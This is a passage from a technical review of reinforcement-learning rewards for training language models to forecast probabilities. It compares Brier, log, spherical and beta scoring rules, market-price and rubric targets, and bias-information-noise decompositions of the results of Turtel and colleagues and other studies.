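Levy also trained models on resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus, letting them read old versions of Wikipedia articles. These models ended up answering 50% to every question, which he blames on the noise in single outcomes. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't obviously explain this, since it normally pushes forecasts away from 50%.

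Training on prices worked better. The next table shows the average cross-entropy reward, where higher is better.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | |

A constant forecast of 50% scores −0.69 whatever the market price. The small models started out far below that, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly above it. Much of the early improvement may have come from avoiding a few very bad answers, each of which could lose up to 5 points. The comparison also favors the trained models because it measures agreement with Polymarket, which they were trained for and Claude was not. It does not show that they predicted the events more accurately.

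Levy's lower limit of −5 on the reward is harmless when the target is a price, because the best forecast still equals the price. If the target were a single outcome, the limit would create the same problem as the floor on AlphaBet's log score. A forecast of 0% would earn a higher average reward than an honest one whenever the true probability was below about 1.8%.

Levy thinks noisy outcomes explain why earlier reinforcement learning had not produced small forecasters that beat larger models. The latest results from Turtel and colleagues weaken that claim, because their 14B model learned from single outcomes and still beat o1. Outcome noise slows training, but training on enough questions can make up for it.

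### Past win rates as targets

Singh and colleagues removed the outcome noise in another way. Their model estimates a team's chance of winning during an American football game. They found that a Brier reward based on the final result worsened the model's calibration, both because a single result is a noisy estimate of the probability and because the updates damaged the model's written reasoning until it no longer made sense.

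They replace the result with an empirical win rate, the share of similar past situations that ended in a win. If teams in such situations had won 70% of the time, a forecast near 70% would earn a high reward whether or not this team went on to win. As with a market price, the target is the same for every rollout and barely depends on luck.

To protect the reasoning, Singh and colleagues either had the model answer without reasoning or masked the gradient on the reasoning text, so that training neither reinforced nor discouraged it. With the mask, the model still reasoned before answering, and its forecasts followed from that reasoning.

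The 7B model matched the betting market's calibration when it answered directly, and it was better calibrated than a much stronger model without special training. But a simple statistical table had the same Brier score as the 7B model, which seems to have learned little for this task beyond what the table contains. The market was slightly more accurate, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information that the models didn't have.

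Football may also be an unusually difficult case for outcome rewards. All the plays in a game share one final result, so a dataset has far fewer independent outcomes than plays. Both earlier studies by Turtel and colleagues, which improved calibration with single outcomes, used questions about many different events.

A developer could count how often teams with a ten-point lead have won, but most questions about world events lack a large set of similar past cases. There is no such set for the 50% tariffs on Indian imports, for example. Past rates are most useful for recurring events such as elections, defaults or storms, and even then they leave out what is new about the current case.

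### Brier as the default

The Tinker recipe shows how routine the Brier reward has become. It runs with a few commands and trains a model on 1,024 yes-or-no questions, with 32 forecasts for each. Always answering 50% scores 0.75, so the reward is evidently 1 − (p − y)². A malformed answer gets 0, the same as the worst possible forecast.

On 256 later questions, training raised the reward from 0.800 to 0.829 for Qwen3.8-27B and from 0.795 to 0.848 for GLM-5.3. Always forecasting the share of yes answers in the training data would have scored 0.771. The Qwen model reached 0.826 halfway through training, then fell to 0.807 before recovering.

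The recipe goes through the questions twice, although Turtel and colleagues found that repeating questions caused severe overfitting. In this recipe, most of the improvement came in the first pass, and the second did no lasting damage. Thinking Machines also warns that Qwen3.8's knowledge cutoff is unconfirmed. The model's earlier training data may cover some of the events, in which case its scores would overstate its forecasting ability.

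Many of the questions are related. A soccer match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid becomes three questions, one on each team winning and one on a tie. The model answers each question separately, so its probabilities may not add up to 100%.

Afifi and colleagues used a similar reward for a more complicated task. Their agent has up to ten turns to search the web, read pages and look up data before it submits a forecast. If it never submits one, it gets a reward of 0.55, well below the 0.75 it could get by always answering 50%, so not submitting is a poor strategy.

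Afifi and colleagues chose questions that Polymarket priced between 10% and 90%, and hid those prices from the model. On 265 test questions, the trained model had a Brier loss of 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 and higher losses for three other leading models. All five models did worse than always answering 50%, which gives a loss of 0.25, though Afifi and colleagues present the result as beating frontier models. Polymarket's prices had a loss of 0.189.

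The training still reduced calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and raised the share of questions on which the model submitted a forecast from 79% to nearly 100%. The model also made fewer searches. Despite these improvements, its forecasts on hard questions without a market price were no better than a coin flip by the Brier score.

### Training without a scoring rule

A forecaster can also learn without any proper score. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) object in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* that outcome rewards arrive slowly and can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess. They had another language model, GLM-5.2, grade the search, the evidence, the inference, the probability and the record of earlier findings at each stage of the research. The grader never saw the outcome. Fabricated facts and other serious errors received a reward of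 −1, while acceptable work received between 0 and 1.

The table shows the Brier loss of the base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, after each addition. The 'fold' tool lets the model replace its accumulated search results with a short summary of its conclusions so far.

| Version | ForecastBench, 229 questions | Polymarket, 126 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, standard tools | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Untrained, with the fold tool | | 0.193 |
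| Fine-tuned on examples | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Then trained on grades with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Then trained on grades with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |

On the Polymarket questions, most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. The grades helped more on ForecastBench, where PPO lowered the loss by 0.041. The sizes of these gains are uncertain because there were so few questions, but the results show that a forecaster can improve its Brier score without receiving one as a reward.

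With this method, honest probabilities are no longer guaranteed to earn the highest expected reward. Two well-argued rollouts that end in 20% and 60% could get the same grade, and if the grader gives higher grades to confident conclusions, the model will learn to be confident. Chai and colleagues prove that their rewards can reduce gradient variance without changing the average update, but they assume that the grades are already calibrated to the final reward.

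Their evidence against outcome rewards comes from 150 attempts at 30 questions, in which rollouts with reasoning errors predicted the outcome about as often as rollouts without them. Outcomes are therefore a poor way to detect such errors, as they argue. But if the errors barely affect accuracy, removing them may not improve forecasts much.

### Commercial interests

Several of these researchers work for companies that sell forecasting systems or related services. Turtel and several of his coauthors work at Lightning Rod Labs, and their studies used questions generated by the company's software. The company's *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (2026) applies the same approach to companies' risk disclosures and presents the software as a platform that can be used on other collections of documents. Mantic is a forecasting company, and Thinking Machines sells the Tinker service, which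 Turtel and colleagues also used to compare rules.

None of them has an obvious financial reason to prefer Brier to the log score, so financial interests matter more for claims about beating leading models. They may also affect which results become public, because a company has little reason to describe failed rewards in detail, even though those are what another developer would most need to know about.

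### Different rules for training and evaluation

Researchers often train with one rule and report results with another. *Future-as-Label* trained a model on the log score and reported a 27% improvement in Brier score as its headline result. Mantic trained on the Brier score and tested with the log-based score that Metaculus uses.

Testing a model with a different rule from the one used in training can be a useful check, because a better forecaster should usually improve under both. It can also expose errors that the training reward barely penalized, such as a Brier-trained model's answer of 0.1% when the true probability is 1%. A developer who knows that the final ranking will use the log score has a reason to train on it, or at least to check the smallest probabilities separately.

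How a study scores missing answers can also change its ranking of models. Afifi and colleagues followed Turtel and colleagues in counting each missing forecast as a Brier loss of 0.25 in evaluation. Since every model they tested had an average loss above 0.25, a model that refused every question would have ranked first.

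## A controlled comparison of five rules

In August 2026, Turtel and colleagues trained five copies of one model on the same questions and changed only the reward. Four ended up with nearly the same Brier score. They differed more in calibration and in the kinds of errors they made, but repeat runs confirmed only some of those differences.

### The setup

Each run used Dr. GRPO to train a LoRA adapter, a small set of parameters added to the base model gpt-oss-120b, for 200 updates with eight rollouts per question. The program kept all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999. The 7,076 training questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026 and asked about outcomes 7 to 90 days ahead.

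For the test, each model answered 965 other questions five times. The main results pool each model's 4,825 forecasts, so they describe a typical single answer. About 28.5% of the test questions resolved to yes.

Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim work at Lightning Rod Labs, which trains prediction agents for customers, as the company explains in *Foresight-32B Beats Frontier LLMs on Live Polymarket Predictions*. The other two authors, Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, are academics who helped develop the error analysis the study relies on. The company's question-generating software is proprietary, which makes the study harder for outsiders to repeat.

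### The two beta rewards

Besides the log, Brier and spherical rules, the study tried Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), from the beta family described earlier. Turtel and colleagues scaled each rule's weights w(p) so that they add up to 1. The rewards follow from the weights:

reward after a yes = −(the integral of (1 − t) w(t) over all t from p to 1)

reward after a no = −(the integral of t w(t) over all t from 0 to p)

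When the answer is yes, the forecast loses points for every decision threshold above it, and when the answer is no, it loses points for every threshold below it. Beta(1,1) gives exactly half the Brier reward.

The next table gives all three rules the same total weight.

| Forecast | Brier | Beta(2,8) | Beta(8,8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.67 | almost 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.44 | 0.002 |
| 30% | 1 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
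| 50% | 1 | 0.28 | 3.14 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 1 | almost 0 | 0.002 |

When the decision threshold is known, Buja and colleagues recommend choosing α and β so that α/(α + β) equals that threshold. Beta(2,8) therefore suits a threshold of 20%, where a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and Beta(8,8) suits a threshold of 50%, where the two are equally bad.

Both rules are strictly proper, but they hardly penalize some large errors. Beta(2,8) penalizes reporting 30% when the true probability is 10% about 700 times as much as reporting 70% when it is 90%. Beta(8,8) penalizes reporting 60% when the true probability is 50% more than 30,000 times as much as reporting 1% when it is 10%. The Brier rule penalizes those last two errors nearly equally.

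In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers call a sharply peaked rule of this kind "practically non-strict". Their example, Beta(30,90), would give almost equal scores to a forecaster who always says 50% and one who always says 85%.

### The main results

| Reward | Brier loss | Log score | ECE | AUC-ROC | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 | 454 |
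| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 2,692 |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | 663 |

Always forecasting 27%, the share of yes answers in the training set, would have given a Brier loss of 0.204 and a log score of −0.598. The untrained model did better than this baseline, and training with the log or Brier reward roughly doubled the gap in Brier loss.

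Turtel and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the test questions 2,000 times. Compared with the untrained model, the Brier reward lowered the Brier loss by 0.0213 (95% interval 0.0118 to 0.0314) and the Beta(8,8) reward lowered it by 0.0130 (0.0013 to 0.0258). The paper reports no such intervals for the differences between rewards. The four best models differ by at most 0.0032, about a sixth of the improvement from training.

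Of the five models, only the log-trained and Brier-trained ones came first on the rule they were trained on. The spherical-trained model came third on the spherical score, with 0.8144 against 0.8177 for the Brier-trained model. The model trained on Beta(2,8) also came third on its own rule, and the one trained on Beta(8,8) came last on its own. In a short run, how much a model can learn from a reward seems to matter more than what the reward measures.

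The weights may explain why Beta(8,8) did so badly. For rollouts clustered around 10%, its advantages are about 800 times smaller than those of the Brier reward. Nearly three quarters of the training questions resolved to no, so low forecasts were presumably right for many of them. The model trained with Beta(8,8) learned almost nothing from such questions once its forecasts were low, so it was in effect training on a smaller dataset. Its calibration error stayed close to that of the untrained model.

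### Bias, information and noise

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score for different reasons. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an example in which forecasters give the probability that two flips of a fair coin both land heads.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sees neither flip | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Sees the first flip | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
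| Mistakes an unrelated flip for the first one | 0% or 50% | 0.25 |
| Sees the first flip, but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 0% or 60% | 0.13 |

The second forecaster's answers vary because of information, and the third's vary just as much because of noise. The fourth has the same information as the second but is biased toward high forecasts.

For real questions, the BIN model (short for bias, information and noise) imagines a hidden quantity Z with a normal distribution and a variance of 1. The event happens if Z is above zero. The forecaster has an imperfect reading of it, Z₀, and the three components are

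bias μ = mean of Z₀ − mean of Z

information γ = covariance of Z₀ and Z

noise δ = variance of Z₀ − γ

The forecast is Φ(Z₀ / √(1 − γ)), where Φ turns a position on the normal curve into a probability. This formula assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. If they knew, they would correct for both, and no analysis of their forecasts could detect either. Bias here means only that forecasts are too high or too low overall. Satopää and colleagues count overconfidence as noise, because it spreads forecasts more widely than the information justifies.

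The method divides an improvement in Brier score among the components by changing them one at a time from the old forecaster's values to the new one's. The result depends on the order of the changes, so the method averages over all six possible orders. The next table shows each component's contribution to the improvement as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier loss.

| Reward | Bias | Information | Noise | Total |
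|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 | 9.95 |
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 | 9.89 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 | 8.13 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 | 8.89 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 | 5.84 |

The totals come from the fitted model and are one to two points below the improvements that Turtel and colleagues observed.

Under every reward, reducing bias accounted for the largest share of the improvement. The untrained model's forecasts were probably too high, since the trained models gave many more low probabilities. Most groups of people in the forecasting tournament that Satopää and colleagues analyzed also overestimated the chance that the status quo would change. But a tutorial on probability helped them mainly by reducing noise, which lowered their Brier loss by 6.2%, while reducing bias lowered it by 0.8%.

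The log-trained and Brier-trained models improved by almost the same total amount. After reduced bias, the largest source of improvement was lower noise for the log-trained model and more information for the Brier-trained model. The fitted statistical model gave a probability of nearly 1 that the log-trained model was less noisy than each of the other trained models.

This difference could matter to users. Low noise would be more important to someone who acts on one answer at a time than to someone who can average several answers to remove some of the noise.

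### One answer, five answers or the median

Turtel and colleagues also scored one answer per question and the median of the five answers. Every column below covers the same models and questions.

| Reward | Brier, single | Brier, pooled | Brier, median | Log, single | Log, pooled | Log, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1665 | 0.1653 | 0.1627 | −0.5170 | −0.5132 | −0.5050 |
| Brier | 0.1655 | 0.1648 | 0.1610 | −0.5160 | −0.5185 | −0.5029 |
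| Spherical | 0.1654 | 0.1680 | 0.1648 | −0.5193 | −0.5273 | −0.5180 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1653 | 0.1677 | 0.1645 | −0.5149 | −0.5223 | −0.5121 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1732 | 0.1731 | 0.1701 | −0.5606 | −0.5536 | −0.5382 |
| Untrained | 0.1867 | 0.1861 | 0.1788 | −0.5583 | −0.5585 | −0.5408 |

The Beta(2,8)-trained model ranks first on both scores for single answers, while the Brier-trained model ranks first on both for the median. The spherical-trained model drops from second to fourth on Brier loss when all five answers are pooled instead of just one being scored. Single and pooled scores both estimate the quality of a typical answer, so any change in order between them is sampling noise. The four best single-answer Brier losses differ by only 0.0012.

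In all three versions, the Brier-trained model has the highest AUC-ROC, the log and Beta(2,8) models have the two lowest calibration errors, and Beta(8,8) is the worst of the trained models on both scores.

Switching the evaluation rule changes the order of the models only slightly. On pooled forecasts, the Brier and log rankings differ only in which of the top two models comes first. Merkle and Steyvers found a much larger difference when they ranked ten people who forecast the same 21 world events, with a correlation of only 0.15 between the Brier and log rankings. One forecaster ranked third under Brier but last under the log score, because some very confident forecasts had been wrong. The trained models are much more alike than those ten people were.

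Taking the median lowered the Brier loss by 0.0026 for the log-trained model and by 0.0038 for the Brier-trained one. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. A median should work similarly, so the log-trained model's smaller gain fits the finding that it had less noise. The median of five samples helped the untrained model most, lowering its loss by 0.0073, about a third of the reduction from Brier training.

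The noise estimates for the other rewards are less reliable. The spherical reward's noise contribution was +1.09 with single answers and −1.52 with the median, and the estimate for Beta(2,8) also changed sign.

Turtel and colleagues suggest combining models trained on different rewards, since their errors may partly cancel. They did not test this.

### Three training runs per rule

The five main models each came from one training run. A run involves random choices, such as which answers the model samples, and a number called the seed sets them. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three seeds each.

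| Measure | Log reward, three runs | Log mean | Brier reward, three runs | Brier mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier loss | 0.1638, 0.1644, 0.1670 | 0.1651 | 0.1682, 0.1669, 0.1635 | 0.1662 |
| Log score | −0.5096, −0.5099, −0.5184 | −0.5126 | −0.5263, −0.5268, −0.5195 | −0.5242 |
| ECE | 0.0336, 0.0312, 0.0632 | 0.0426 | 0.0732, 0.0589, 0.0645 | 0.0655 |
| AUC-ROC | 0.7431, 0.7401, 0.7354 | 0.7395 | 0.7331, 0.7334, 0.7521 | 0.7395 |

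The original ranking did not hold. The Brier reward lost its lead in AUC-ROC and its small lead in Brier loss. The log reward now has a lower Brier loss by 0.0011, but runs with the same reward differ by up to 0.0047, so neither reward has a demonstrated advantage on that measure.

The log reward's better calibration is more believable, though one of its three runs was worse calibrated than the best Brier run. Chance also inflates all the measured calibration errors. With 965 questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an error of about 0.03 if its forecasts filled the ten bins evenly, and two of the log-trained models are close to that.

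The clearest difference is in the log score, where every log run beat every Brier run. If the rewards were equivalent, three runs of each would split this cleanly, in either direction, one time in ten. The mean gap in log score is about ten times the gap in Brier loss, yet for small errors in forecasts between 30% and 50%, the log rule's penalty is only two to two and a half times Brier's. The Brier-trained models therefore probably made more of the mistakes that hurt their log scores near 0% or 100%, where the Brier reward penalizes errors relatively lightly.

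The differences in bias, information and noise also held. Compared with the log-trained models, the Brier-trained ones gained 2.46% from more information but lost 2.28% to noise and 1.19% to bias. Each difference had a probability above 0.999 under the fitted model. That figure overstates how reliably new training runs would show the same pattern, because the method assumes that all three runs with a given reward have the same bias, information and noise, and three runs are too few to justify 99.9% confidence about a fourth.

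"More information" also needs careful reading here, since the average AUC-ROC was identical. In the BIN model, how well forecasts separate events from non-events depends on

γ² / (γ + δ)

A forecaster can raise both γ and δ without changing this ratio by making more extreme forecasts. Suppose information and noise are both 0.30. If the forecaster moves every forecast 20% farther from the average on the normal-curve scale, the estimated information rises to 0.35 and the noise to 0.46, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new and the order of the forecasts is unchanged.

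The Brier-trained models may therefore have given more extreme probabilities than the log-trained ones without having more information about the outcomes. Their higher calibration error also suggests this. AUC-ROC is inconclusive because Turtel and colleagues averaged each model's five answers before this decomposition, and averaged answers could separate events better than single answers do.

### Limits of the comparison

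The spherical and beta rewards had only one run each. The spherical-trained model's Brier loss was 0.0027 above the log-trained model's, which is less than the difference between two log runs with different seeds. The study therefore gives no good reason to rank the spherical rule below the log and Brier rules. The case against Beta(8,8) is stronger, because its Brier loss of 0.1731 and calibration error of 0.0954 are worse than those of any log or Brier run. Its weight function may explain why.

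All five runs used the same learning rate, although the rewards produce updates of different sizes. For rollouts clustered around 30%, advantages under the log reward are about five times as large as under Beta(8,8). The optimizer reduces some of this difference, but a rule could still have done worse because the shared settings suited it badly. Turtel and colleagues chose the settings from the range that Tinker's documentation recommends and did not tune them for each reward. The comparison is fair for a developer who plans to use default settings, but it doesn't show how well each reward could do with tuning.

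The models also used different amounts of computation. The Beta(8,8) model's answers were the longest, about seven times as long as the spherical-trained model's, but its forecasts scored the worst, so longer answers did not generally mean better forecasts. The two models with the longest answers, Brier and Beta(8,8), did have the largest information contributions. Longer answers may have helped them use the news summaries, or this may be a coincidence among five runs. The study doesn't report answer lengths for the repeat runs, so the log reward's shorter answers may also be an accident of one seed.

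The low share of yes answers particularly affects the result for Beta(2,8). The question "Will the tariffs end?" could have been worded "Will the tariffs remain?", which turns a forecast of 10% into one of 90%. The other four rules treat the two versions identically, but Beta(2,8) gives almost no weight to forecasts near 90%. Beta(2,8) would probably do much worse on questions that mostly resolve to yes. Merkle and Steyvers suggest that an asymmetric rule may be more useful in the forecasting project they studied, where a yes always meant a change from the status quo.

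The limit of 0.001 on forecasts removed the log rule's most extreme penalties. The log runs show that a log reward can train this model well with that limit, but not what would happen without it. They also don't explain the instability Mantic reported. The study includes no gradient norms or training curves, so readers can't check whether training was less stable with the log reward.

A test set this small can't measure how well a model forecasts very rare events. Suppose a tenth of the 965 questions had a true probability of 1%, and a model answered 0.1% to all of them. Its average Brier loss would rise by 0.000008, and its average log score would fall by 0.0014, which is still well below the differences between seeds. Two of the trained models could therefore disagree tenfold about every rare event in the test without the difference showing in any of the tables above.
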